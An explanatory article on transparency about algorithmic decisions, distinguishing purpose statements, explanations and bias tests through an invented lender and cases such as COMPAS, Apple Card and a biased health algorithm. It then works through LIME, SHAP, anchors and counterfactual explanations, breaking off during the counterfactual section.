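# Transparency about AI decisions: stated purpose, explanation and bias testing

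## Three disclosures about one AI decision

Banks, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a visit from a welfare inspector. Transparency about these decisions means telling the people affected, and the bodies that supervise these organisations, what the system is for, how it reached a particular decision, or whether its results differ between groups of people.

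An invented lender shows the difference. It uses a computer model to give each loan applicant a score, approves everyone with 60 points or more, and refuses one applicant who scores 36. The lender could then make any of these statements:

- "We use a model to estimate repayment."
- "Your short time at this address counted most against you."
- "We approve applicants born abroad two-thirds as often as others."

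All three could be true at once. The sentence about estimating repayment is a *purpose statement*, a disclosure that an organisation uses AI, including the task, the people it is used on and its role in the decision. This one is incomplete because it omits whether a loan officer can overrule the score. The sentence about the address is an *explanation*, an account of how the model produced an output. The approval figure comes from a *bias test*, which measures whether a model's outputs or errors differ between groups.

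### From application to refusal

A *model* here is a mathematical rule that turns facts about an applicant into a number. The facts, such as income, debts and time at the current address, are its *inputs*. The number is the *score*, and the *threshold* is the score at which the lender approves the loan. A learning program fits the rule to *training data*, in this case the records of past borrowers and what became of their loans. The *target variable* is the quantity the model learns to predict.

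Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, set out this chain in a way that shows where it can go wrong. The lender wants to know whether this person will repay, and nobody can observe that on the day of the application. So it estimates a probability and approves when

p̂(x̃) > τ

where x̃ stands for the applicant's details as the lender holds them, p̂ for the model's estimate and τ for the threshold. The details may contain mistakes, and the model only approximates the true probability. Even a lender with perfect records and the true odds would turn away some people who would have paid, because some people with poor odds do pay.

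The lender chooses the threshold. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes the simplest case, in which a wrong approval and a wrong refusal cost the same. The decision maker then makes the fewest errors by approving whenever repayment is more likely than not. A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan will set a higher threshold. The applicant with 36 points therefore failed partly because of the model's estimate and partly because of the lender's decision about how much risk to take, and explaining the model's inner workings would not reveal that decision.

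Choosing the target variable also takes judgement. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) starts from the problem that nobody can observe the ideal target, so developers train and evaluate on stand-ins. A lender that cares about repayment over the whole life of a loan might use missed payments in the first year, which it knows sooner. Results can depend heavily on which stand-in the developer picks. A model can also do well on a reasonable stand-in while strongly predicting something it should not track, such as race or gender.

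Two organisations may be involved in producing one score. Under Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, the *provider* develops or commissions the system and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses it. A lender that buys its model is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both provider and deployer. This split affects disclosure because a provider may know the training data well but not know how loan officers use the score.

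A *protected group* consists of people who share a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. *Classification* lists race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth among the categories in United States law, so the lender's foreign-born applicants would count as one. The lender's model does not receive country of birth, but it does receive time at the current address, which is short for people who immigrated last year. This makes time at the current address a *proxy*, an input that carries information about a protected characteristic without stating it.

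Inputs that are each weakly correlated with a sensitive trait can together predict it. In the textbook's example, visiting the website Pinterest had a small correlation with being female in the United States. That correlation was much too small to reveal one person's gender, but a full browsing history contains enough similar correlations to guess it fairly accurately. Deleting the sensitive input therefore achieves little, because a model trained on the remaining inputs can end up computing practically the same thing.

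### What each disclosure is about

| Disclosure | Question | Unit | Evidence | Main reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose statement | What does the lender use the model for? | The system | Design documents, contracts, staff procedures | Applicants and the public, before any decision |
| Explanation | How did this applicant come to score 36? | One decision | The model and this applicant's inputs | The refused applicant |
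| Bias test | Do outcomes or errors differ between groups? | A population of applicants | Many applicants' outcomes, with their group membership | Regulators and auditors |

*AI Governance Roundtable #2* (Chen, 2024), a report on a discussion that AI Singapore held with regulators, companies and academics, divides the readers in much the same way. Users need to know that AI is involved and where to turn if something goes wrong. Someone a bank has refused needs to know which factors counted, and a regulator needs evidence on fairness and non-discrimination. The division is not exact, because some explanations are global, meaning they describe the model's behaviour in general, and these interest auditors more than applicants.

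One disclosure cannot replace another because their units differ. If the lender's other foreign-born applicants had all been long settled and had all passed, the bias test result would have been quite different. The letter to the applicant with 36 points would have been the same, because neither that applicant's inputs nor the model would have changed. Similarly, the two-thirds figure is compatible with almost any reason for an individual refusal, including a typing error in an address history. The lender could have written its purpose statement before the model existed.

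An AI system's stated purpose can be accurate even when its results are biased, as with Amsterdam's Smart Check. The city built the system to pick out applications for social assistance that needed further investigation. Its entry in the Dutch government's public algorithm register, on Overheid.nl, described this task, the training on historical data, the number of data points (15) and the check of each result by an employee. The entry also reported that the city had analysed the algorithm for bias. But according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of a reporting project on the case, the city had already had to revise the algorithm after biased results in testing, and some biases remained in the live pilot, including against women. The Pulitzer Center's account of the same investigation gives the pilot's outcome as "still not fair and effective". The city scrapped the system.

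In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card, a credit card underwritten by Goldman Sachs, had offered him a limit 20 times his wife's, and that customer service could not tell him why. The New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates lenders in the state, ran a regression analysis on nearly 400,000 New York applications. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no unlawful discrimination, but it faulted the bank on transparency. The law required lenders to explain refusals but not the size of a credit limit. When the Department asked, the bank could name the factors behind its decision on every person who had complained of discrimination, though its customers had not received those reasons.

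The regulator's comparison held credit characteristics equal. According to the same report, women and minorities in the United States generally still qualify for less credit, at higher cost, than white men. A raw comparison of approvals, like the lender's two-thirds figure, doesn't adjust for credit characteristics and could therefore give a different result.

A faithful explanation can also fail to reveal the main fault. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to select patients with complex health needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted health care costs rather than illness, and unequal access to care meant that less money was spent on Black patients. By the study's estimate, removing the disparity would raise the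 percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5.

The model's stated aim was to assess need, but its target variable was cost. An accurate explanation of one patient's low score would have listed the inputs that pointed to low future spending, without revealing this mismatch. Some bias tests would also have missed it, because the model predicted costs equally well for both groups, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) points out. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity check would have cleared the model. The 2025 paper also tested AEquity, a tool that can help catch such mismatches early, on 1,024 patient records and found that this small sample was enough to identify the least biased of several candidate targets.

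### What "unintended" means

The New York regulator's report distinguishes two legal categories of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* is the intentional use of a prohibited characteristic such as sex. *Disparate impact* arises when a policy that is neutral on its face produces unequal outcomes for a protected group, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The cost-predicting algorithm fits the second category, since cost was a convenient measure that seemed to work.

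*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2026), a law review article written around 2019, traces many such results to designers who miss the signs of structural discrimination in their data. Katyal calls these errors of omission "innocent by nature" but warns that they can still reproduce past prejudice. At the invented lender, an analyst may have kept time at address as an input because it predicted repayment among past borrowers, and never thought about immigrants.

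"Unintended" is a claim about what people were trying to do, so an unintended result may still have been foreseeable or unlawful. A bias test cannot establish intention, because a lender that wanted to keep immigrants out could choose the same input and get the same two-thirds figure. Nor does the figure identify the cause, which could be the address input, a badly chosen target variable, or a real difference in repayment.

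### Accountability

Much of the case for disclosure rests on accountability, a word that Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, likened to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

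Bovens requires that the actor could face consequences, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. The consequences can be informal, and they can come from someone other than the forum. For example, an ombudsman who cannot fine anyone may still prompt a parliament to act. Openness alone does not meet the definition, since it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. By this standard, posting all its disclosures on a website does not make a lender accountable, though a forum could use them to hold it to account.

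Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but the definition also applies to a private lender if somebody can name the forum. A refused applicant is a weak forum, able to ask questions but seldom able to impose consequences. A regulator with enforcement powers is much stronger. In the Apple Card affair, the Department examined thousands of pages of records, interviewed witnesses, had the bank explain individual decisions and published its judgement. During the investigation, the bank and Apple started a programme to help refused applicants qualify.

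### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Bovens's actor must both explain and justify a decision, which are separate tasks. An explanation describes how the decision arose, while a justification gives reasons why it is acceptable. The lender explains the score of 36 by pointing to the applicant's short time at the address. To justify the refusal, the lender would have to show, mostly with information from outside the model, that time at an address helps predict repayment, that the lender holds the right date for this applicant, that the law allows it to use the input, and that a threshold of 60 is defensible given whom it excludes.

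Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, uses this distinction in an argument about credit scoring. People expect a judge to give the facts of the case, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not a record of firing neurons. A judge who relies on an expert witness cannot just write that the expert decided, and Górski holds that the same is true of a bank that relies on a credit score. Górski concludes that a consumer's legal right to an explanation should include a justification.

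Writers disagree about how explanation relates to justification. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats explanation as one part of justification. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) says that a justification states why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone actually reached it. If a justification need not match the real process, an organisation can refuse people on one ground and defend the refusal on another. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) warns that such a defence, by giving an unjustifiable decision a rational-sounding basis, can nudge people into not contesting it.

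American courts have a rule against government agencies doing the same thing. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) describes how courts review an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave at the time and distrust reasons it supplies later. The rule suits lenders as well. A justification is useful only if it defends the grounds on which the model actually scored the applicant, and finding those grounds requires a *faithful* explanation, one that reports what produced the output. Górski's argument is therefore best read as a case against giving only an explanation.

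A duty to give reasons does not guarantee that anyone gets a justification. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that restrict a user's content to state which rule they applied and why the content falls under it. Brandes examined one such statement from each of 25 platforms, using a language model to code them and checking its grades by hand. In 18 of the statements, no free text explained why the content fell under the rule. The sample is small, but most of these platforms named a ground for the restriction without explaining why it applied.

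## Stating what the AI is for

The invented lender could answer a demand for a purpose statement with one sentence on its website:

> We use advanced analytics, including AI, to support responsible lending decisions.

The lender's statement would probably be true however it used the model. "Support" could describe a score that a loan officer glances at or one that alone determines the outcome. The statement also leaves out whom the lender scores and what the model predicts.

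A checkable statement is one that somebody with access to the lender's records could find to be untrue. The lender might write:

> We use a statistical model to score everyone who applies for a personal loan. The score estimates the chance that a borrower will make every payment in the first year. We approve applicants who score 60 points or more and refuse the rest, unless a loan officer overrules the score and records why. We do not use the score to set interest rates, collect debts or sell other products. Our head of credit risk is responsible for the model.

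| Part | What the lender commits to | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Scoring personal loan applications | Business loans scored with the same model |
| People affected | Every applicant | Applicants whom staff waved through without a score |
| Target variable | Every payment made in the first year | Training code that predicts profit per customer |
| Role in the decision | Approval at 60; officers can overrule a refusal | A refusal at 64 |
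| Excluded uses | No pricing, debt collection or sales | A pricing formula with the score as an input |
| Responsible person | Head of credit risk | A head of credit risk who has never reviewed the model |

Even this version can mislead. If loan officers are free to overrule the score but never do, the statement is still true, but applicants will overestimate the officers' role in the decision. A lender could make the statement more credible by adding how many refusals its officers overturned last year.

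Listing the excluded uses matters because a score is easy to reuse once it exists. The lender's debt collectors would find it useful to know who is likely to miss a payment, and nothing technical stops them from looking at the score.

### Where the statements appear

The application form is the obvious place for a lender to state what its AI is for. Colorado and the EU have both passed laws requiring notices to individuals. In a notice, the lender can briefly state that it uses a model, what the model is for, and whom to contact. The applicant receives this information while they can still go to another lender. But nobody collects these notices, so they can't be counted, and a researcher who wanted to compare lenders would have to apply to them all.

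Since February 2025, Australian government departments and agencies have had to publish a statement about their use of AI. Many of these statements are hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), which summarises research led from the University of Sydney.

Two other documents pass from provider to deployer, and the public may never see them. A *model card* is a short standard description that accompanies a trained model. Researchers at Google proposed the format in 2019. It covers the developer's intended uses and users, out-of-scope uses, the data, and the test results. *Instructions for use* are the system's manual. They matter legally in the EU because the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider specifies in them, in its sales material and in its technical documentation. Model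 cards have no central register either. But if the lender bought its model, anyone with both documents could check whether the lender's stated use goes beyond the provider's, without access to the model.

Public registers collect purpose statements in one place and record the same fields for every system. Governments run most of the well-known registers, but the OECD's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024) also covers those that universities, companies and civil society organisations publish.

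Britain introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. According to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, the template has a plain-language summary for the public and a longer part for experts, and covers how a tool works, what it is for and how it affects decisions. The *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* defines "algorithmic tool" broadly and includes products that public bodies buy. OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that publication became mandatory for central government in 2025 and that the register held 125 records by April 2026. The government kept its promise to publish, by the end of 2025, a record of every in-scope tool that its departments had identified by March of that year. The promise did not cover the public bodies attached to those departments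 or any tools that the departments had failed to identify.

The Dutch register is more than ten times larger. On 5 June 2026, the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions, up from 1,034 the previous July, and 513 affiliated organisations. Each entry describes the algorithm and has fields for its category, status and any impact assessment, but organisations can leave fields blank. For example, one municipal system checks residents' details when they use civil services online. Its entry on Overheid.nl lists it under "impactful algorithms", but the impact assessment field reads "Field not filled in". The system was still in development, so the assessment may have come later.

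American federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI "use cases", which the White House's Office of Management and Budget combines. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), the 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses, and agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them. The inventory has fields for the type of use, its stage of development, who built it and whether it is "high-impact". For a high-impact use, the agency must also report on testing before deployment, impact assessment, monitoring and appeals. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of this information. Most entries also gave no details of how the agency had developed the system.

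The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems. Providers will enter each system's intended purpose, a short description of its data and logic, and its market status. Entries on policing and migration will go into a section closed to the public. There is no meaningful count of entries yet because the Act's duties for high-risk systems have not taken effect.

The totals are a poor guide to how much AI a government uses. NASA, the American space agency, went from 18 entries in 2024 to 425 in 2025. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman said the agency's actual use had not changed much and attributed the rise to more comprehensive reporting. Estimates of the overall increase also differ. Brookings puts it at 69%, and Global Government Forum, which starts from a lower total for 2024, puts it at 105%.

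### Silence

A register lists only the systems that organisations declare. On the Dutch dashboard, Amsterdam had 69 descriptions and Utrecht 45. Maastricht, Dordrecht and Deventer had joined the register but published nothing, and Amstelveen, Nieuwegein and Roermond had not joined. Some of those six municipalities may have nothing to declare, but a resident cannot tell from the dashboard whether that is the reason.

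In July 2025, Dutch organisations had no general duty to register their algorithms. That month, the data protection authority called in *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) for a duty covering all government organisations. Official targets at the time were modest. The Dutch government told parliament in a document that the economic affairs ministry wanted its organisations, by the end of 2025, to have finished an inventory, registered all high-risk AI systems and registered at least one "impactful" algorithm each, if they had any.

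Agencies do not always disclose their AI systems, even when the law requires it. California's agencies must report every year on the "high-risk" decision systems they use. They reported none in 2025 and six a year later, including systems they had failed to report the first time (Johnson, 2026, *California admits using high-risk AI*). The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) initially left 66 AI uses out of its mandatory reporting, including the facial recognition system of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations. The department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, reported the omissions in February 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

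Some government uses of AI can lawfully go undisclosed. The federal inventory does not cover the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies, and Brookings notes that it also omits AI used through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office that the Trump administration set up in 2025.

Agencies can also disclose less because of how the rules define the systems they cover. Under the Biden administration, agencies had to give details of any system that affected rights or safety and would "control or significantly influence" outcomes. The Trump administration narrowed this to systems whose output is "the principal basis" for a decision or action. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that agencies had downgraded 32 of them, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. One group of downgraded tools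 helps FBI field offices sort threats. Agencies justified more than half of the 32 downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

Agencies also listed 110 uses that they presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that the definition of high-impact was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who had worked on the Biden policy, said in the same article that it is much easier to tell whether AI is part of a decision process at all. Friedler's test is better for this purpose because, under the narrower definition, the invented lender could point to its loan officers' power to overrule the AI and argue that a human being is the principal basis for every refusal.

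An organisation can also withdraw information it has already published. When DHS updated its inventory in July 2026, it removed everything about risk management from the entry for one high-impact tool, according to FedScoop. The deleted fields had all read "in-progress", so readers lost little beyond the department's admission that the work was unfinished. By October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) had judged in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's own minimal standards.

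### Use beyond the stated purpose

Prosecutors in Wisconsin believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the court ordered a report on him, which included his scores from COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that an offender will commit another crime.

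The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) records that Northpointe, a private company, designed COMPAS to help the state's corrections department place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. COMPAS compares a person's history with data on a similar group. It produces three scores from one to ten, for misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending, and Loomis scored high on all three.

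The report before the judge included a statement of what the scores were for. Under it, officials were to use the scores to identify people who would benefit from help and to decide what their supervision should target, but not to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison.

The prosecution nevertheless cited the scores as factors in determining the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment. Loomis received consecutive sentences of four and seven years, which included six years of initial confinement.

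Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about prison and that courts knew very little about how it worked. They did not even know, he said, whether it compared defendants with people from Wisconsin or from another state. Northpointe treated how it weighted the factors as a trade secret. The judge replied that he had used the scores only to corroborate his findings and would have imposed the same sentence without them.

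In July 2016 the state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It accepted the judge's account and concluded that he had given the scores "little or no weight". It also ruled that risk scores may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. A judge who considers the scores must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings, including that the tool was not developed for sentencing and that some studies, in a dispute over its error rates, had raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders.

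The court explained well why the original purpose matters. COMPAS addresses treatment needs and the risk of reoffending, but a sentence is also meant to punish and deter. Being likely to reoffend does not make someone deserve a longer sentence, and the court called the tool "a poor fit" for deciding length and severity.

The Supreme Court's line between permitted and forbidden uses of the score is harder to defend. A judge may not let the score determine whether someone goes to prison, but may count it as one reason to think that the person cannot live safely in the community. For a defendant like Loomis, who was asking for probation, those are nearly the same question. The main safeguard was a longer warning in presentence reports, which already carried one. The Supreme Court itself found that the judge knew about the existing warning when he sentenced Loomis.

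Nobody hid the change of use. Probation and parole departments adopted risk assessment tools first, and judges took them up later. By 2016, several states required judges to have these assessments at sentencing. Each step must have looked small, since the score was already in the file. The invented lender's debt collectors would be in much the same position.

### A target variable that does not match the purpose

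An organisation can disclose its AI system, use it only as promised, and still be wrong about what the system measures. American health systems made this mistake with an algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of how ill they were.

Suppose two patients are equally sick, and each needs care worth $10,000 next year. One gets all of it, while the other has more trouble getting to a doctor and receives only $7,000 worth. A model that predicts costs perfectly will give the second patient a lower score. If that patient continued to receive 70% of the care they needed, they would have to need about $14,300 worth to get the same score as the first, so among people with equal scores, those with worse access are sicker.

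Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern between Black and White patients, using signs of uncontrolled illness as evidence. The algorithm they studied represented a commercial approach that affected millions of people. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* points out that these programmes have limited places. Ranking patients by cost therefore gave places to healthier White patients ahead of sicker Black patients, and correcting this would have more than doubled the Black share of those selected.

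The measurements came from a single algorithm at one academic medical centre, and the researchers acknowledged that the results may not hold elsewhere, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The team later developed a corrected version whose predictions were fairer and more accurate. The lesson about target variables applies whenever a group has worse access to care and the model learns from spending, whatever the exact size of the disparity.

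Suppose a hospital had published an honest purpose statement: "We use a model to find patients with complex health needs, so that our care managers can offer them extra help." This would have accurately described the hospital's aim. An accurate explanation of a patient's low score would have added only that the patient had few appointments and low past spending. Most patients would have found that reassuring, since healthy people also have few appointments.

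Neither disclosure compares the score with how sick people are. Finding the fault required a separate measure of illness and enough patients to compare groups at the same score. The doctors and nurses who used the scores would have struggled to notice it. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests they may not have known that a low score for a Black patient could reflect years of too little treatment.

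A statement that named the target variable would have been better. "The model predicts next year's health care costs" admits no fault, and many readers would have passed over it, but it gives an expert somewhere to start. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* calls this kind of fault *label bias*, the use of a biased proxy for what the model should ideally predict. The checklist has developers consider whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' health outcomes or needs. People outside the hospital can't consider this until the hospital discloses the target.

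The lender's target, whether a borrower makes every payment in the first year, should prompt the same sort of question. A seasonal worker who misses one payment each winter but always catches up by spring counts as a failure in the training data, even if they repay the whole loan.

### Whether they are worth having

In practice, purpose statements come before the other disclosures, because people who do not know that a model scored them cannot ask how it reached the score or whether it treats their group differently. Loomis could bring an expert to court because the scores were in his file, with a note on what they were for. While California was reporting no high-risk systems, the people affected by those six systems had much less information.

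A stated purpose is also the only one of the three disclosures that lets people object to the task itself. According to FedScoop, the 2025 federal inventory showed that the Administration for Children and Families, an agency within the health department, was using two AI tools to find job descriptions and grants that conflict with President Trump's orders against diversity programmes. A reader can approve or disapprove of that without knowing how accurate the tools are. In January 2026 the DHS inventory named Palantir for the first time, though observers had long assumed that the data analysis company was a supplier. FedScoop reported that the entry described a tool that helps deportation officers extract information from criminal records and warrants.

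Critics say that purpose statements take almost no effort to write and that nobody checks them, and there is good evidence for this. In 2024 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the Department of Homeland Security did not verify whether the systems in its AI inventory were AI, and that one of the two cybersecurity systems listed was not. Unchecked registers also reward omission, because an agency that leaves out a system avoids the questions that a complete entry would invite.

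This is a strong objection to vague statements and to registers that nobody audits. It is much weaker against a statement like the lender's longer one, which an outsider could use to show that the lender was not doing what it said. Different people can check different parts of that statement. An applicant refused with 64 points would know that something was wrong if the letter gave the score. Only someone with access to the training code could confirm the target variable. Finding a system that the lender had never declared would take an investigator who could search its computers, much as it took an inspector general to report the 66 missing uses at DHS.

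## Explaining a single decision after the fact

The invented lender's purpose statement does not show how the refused applicant came to score 36. The model does, and it is short enough to write out:

score = 20 + 0.6 × income in thousands + 4 × years at address − 15 × missed payments

The applicant earns 45 thousand, has lived at the same address for one year and has missed one payment, so the score is 20 + 27 + 4 − 15 = 36. On average, the lender's applicants earn 50 thousand, have lived at the same address for five years and have missed 0.4 payments, so the average score is 64.

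The formula is a global explanation because it covers everybody. A *local* explanation covers one case, and the most important factors can differ between the two. Applicants have missed 0.4 payments on average, so at least 60% of them have missed none, and a clean record earns them only six points more than the average record would. An applicant with three missed payments loses 39 points by the same comparison.

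Few models are as easy to write out as the lender's formula. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes a small neural network trained to predict law students' grades from three inputs. Even this network had 941 adjustable weights, and a list of them would tell a student almost nothing. An organisation with such a model can use a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method computes from the finished model. Four such methods are LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals, all of which can work by changing the inputs and recording what happens to the output. The lender's formula hardly needs these methods, but a reader can use it to check their results by hand.

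### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, approximates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near the case in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. For the refused applicant, it would work like this:

1. Make many copies of the applicant with some of the inputs changed.
2. Run each copy through the model and record the score.
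3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the applicant.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the copies' scores.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, π gives each copy its weight, L measures how far g's outputs are from f's on the weighted copies, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. In the original version, L adds up the squared errors, and a copy's weight falls off exponentially with the square of its distance from the real case. For text, the copies are the same document with words deleted.

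A copy of the applicant with income changed to 50 thousand scores 39. One with time at the address changed to three years scores 44, and one with no missed payment scores 51. LIME would recover the lender's weights of 0.6, 4 and −15 from enough copies like these, except the weights of any inputs that the complexity penalty removed.

LIME recovers the weights exactly only because the lender's formula is a straight line in every input. Suppose the lender stopped counting years at an address after the tenth. LIME would still find a weight of 4 for this applicant, but it would find zero for somebody with 20 years at the same address. For somebody with nine years, the weight would fall in between and depend on how quickly LIME reduces the influence of more distant sample points, which the user sets.

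LIME's weights are rates of change per unit of input, so they do not show how much each input contributed to the refusal. The missed payment has the largest weight partly because the formula counts income in thousands and missed payments one at a time. Nair, Feng and colleagues at the American bank Wells Fargo also point out, in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), that a refused applicant may be far from any approved one. A simple model that fits well near the refused applicant may then fit badly over the distance the explanation has to cover.

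### SHAP

SHAP is a *feature attribution* method, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. The applicant scored 28 points below the average, and SHAP divides those 28 points among the three inputs.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the method from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had worked out in 1953 how to share the winnings of a team among players who contribute different amounts. The contribution of a player may depend on who has already joined, so Shapley's solution averages over all the possibilities. For an input i, out of n inputs in total, the formula is

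φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other inputs, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The value v(S) is the model's output when it is given the applicant's real values for the inputs in S and stand-in values for the rest. The second bracket is the change in output from adding input i to S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

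With the lender's averages as stand-ins, three inputs make eight subsets:

| Values taken from the applicant | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | Approve |
| Income | 61 | Approve |
| Years at address | 48 | Refuse |
| Missed payments | 55 | Refuse |
| Income and years | 45 | Refuse |
| Income and missed payments | 52 | Refuse |
| Years and missed payments | 39 | Refuse |
| All three | 36 | Refuse |

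Adding the applicant's years at the address lowers the score by 16 points every time, from 64 to 48, from 61 to 45, from 55 to 39 and from 52 to 36. The weighted average is also −16. For a formula like the lender's, Lundberg and Lee show that there is a shortcut, which is to multiply each weight by the applicant's distance from the average:

- Income: 0.6 × (45 − 50) = −3
- Years at address: 4 × (1 − 5) = −16
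- Missed payments: −15 × (1 − 0.4) = −9

These sum to −28, the whole gap between 64 and 36. Lundberg and Lee call this property *local accuracy*. They proved that only one way of dividing up the output has this property and two others: a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. But the proof takes v as given, and defining v involves a good deal of choice.

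One choice is which output to explain. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) found that attributions for the same model can disagree about the most important input depending on whether they explain a probability, its log odds (the logarithm of the odds) or the final decision. The table shows how this can happen. The lender would approve the average applicant. If the average values are replaced one at a time with this applicant's, the decision becomes a refusal as soon as either the years at the address or the missed payment is replaced. Replacing income never changes the decision. Shapley's formula therefore attributes the refusal equally to the address and the missed payment, although the address lost the applicant almost twice as many points.

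The number of subsets doubles with each new input, so 30 inputs produce more than a billion. For large models, SHAP software therefore estimates the average from a sample of subsets or uses shortcuts designed for a particular type of model.

### Anchors

An anchor is a rule that is nearly always enough to produce the outcome, whatever the other inputs are. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed it two years after LIME. For the refused applicant, a rule might be:

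> At most one year at the address and at least one missed payment: refuse.

An anchor has two measurements. Its *precision* is the probability that a case gets the same outcome as the applicant, given that it meets the rule:

precision(R) = P( f(z) = f(x) | z meets rule R )

Here f stands for the decision, x for the applicant and z for a randomly drawn case. A rule's *coverage* is the share of all cases that meet it. *MAnchors* (2025) describes the method as a search for the rule with the widest coverage among those that very probably reach a required precision. The method estimates precision from samples, so it can't be certain that a rule reaches the required level.

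Anyone who meets the lender's rule has at most 20 + 4 − 15 = 9 points before income, so they need to earn at least 85 thousand to pass. If 97% of the sampled cases that meet the rule have an income below that, the rule's precision is at least 97%. Adding "and an income below 85 thousand" would raise the precision to 100%, but the rule would cover fewer people. Dropping the missed payment from the rule would cover more people, including newcomers with clean records, who pass with an income of 60 thousand.

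Unlike LIME's weights, the rule above has a boundary, so it is easier to apply to somebody else. In the 2018 user study, people with anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more precisely, and with less effort, than people with linear explanations or none. But the Alan Turing Institute notes in its guidance that the method has to divide continuous inputs such as income into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds. The Institute also notes that the method may find no suitable rule when the required precision is too high.

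An anchor is also easy to misread as advice. The refused applicant might conclude that they would pass without the missed payment, but they would score 51, which is still too low to pass.

### Counterfactuals

A *counterfactual explanation* states which change in the inputs would have changed the outcome. Wachter and colleagues gave the example of an applicant whom a lender refuses on an income of £30,000 and would have approved on £45,000. They searched for the smallest such change by solving

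min over x′, max over λ:  λ ( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′)

where x is the applicant, x′ an altered version of the applicant, y′ the score to reach and d the distance between the two versions. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises large changes. The search raises λ until x′ is close enough to the target.

The refused applicant needs 24 more points, so the lender's counterfactuals take only division:

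- *Address.* 24 ÷ 4 = 6 more years. With seven years at the address, the applicant would score 60.
- *Income.* 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40 thousand more. With an income of 85 thousand, the applicant would score 60.
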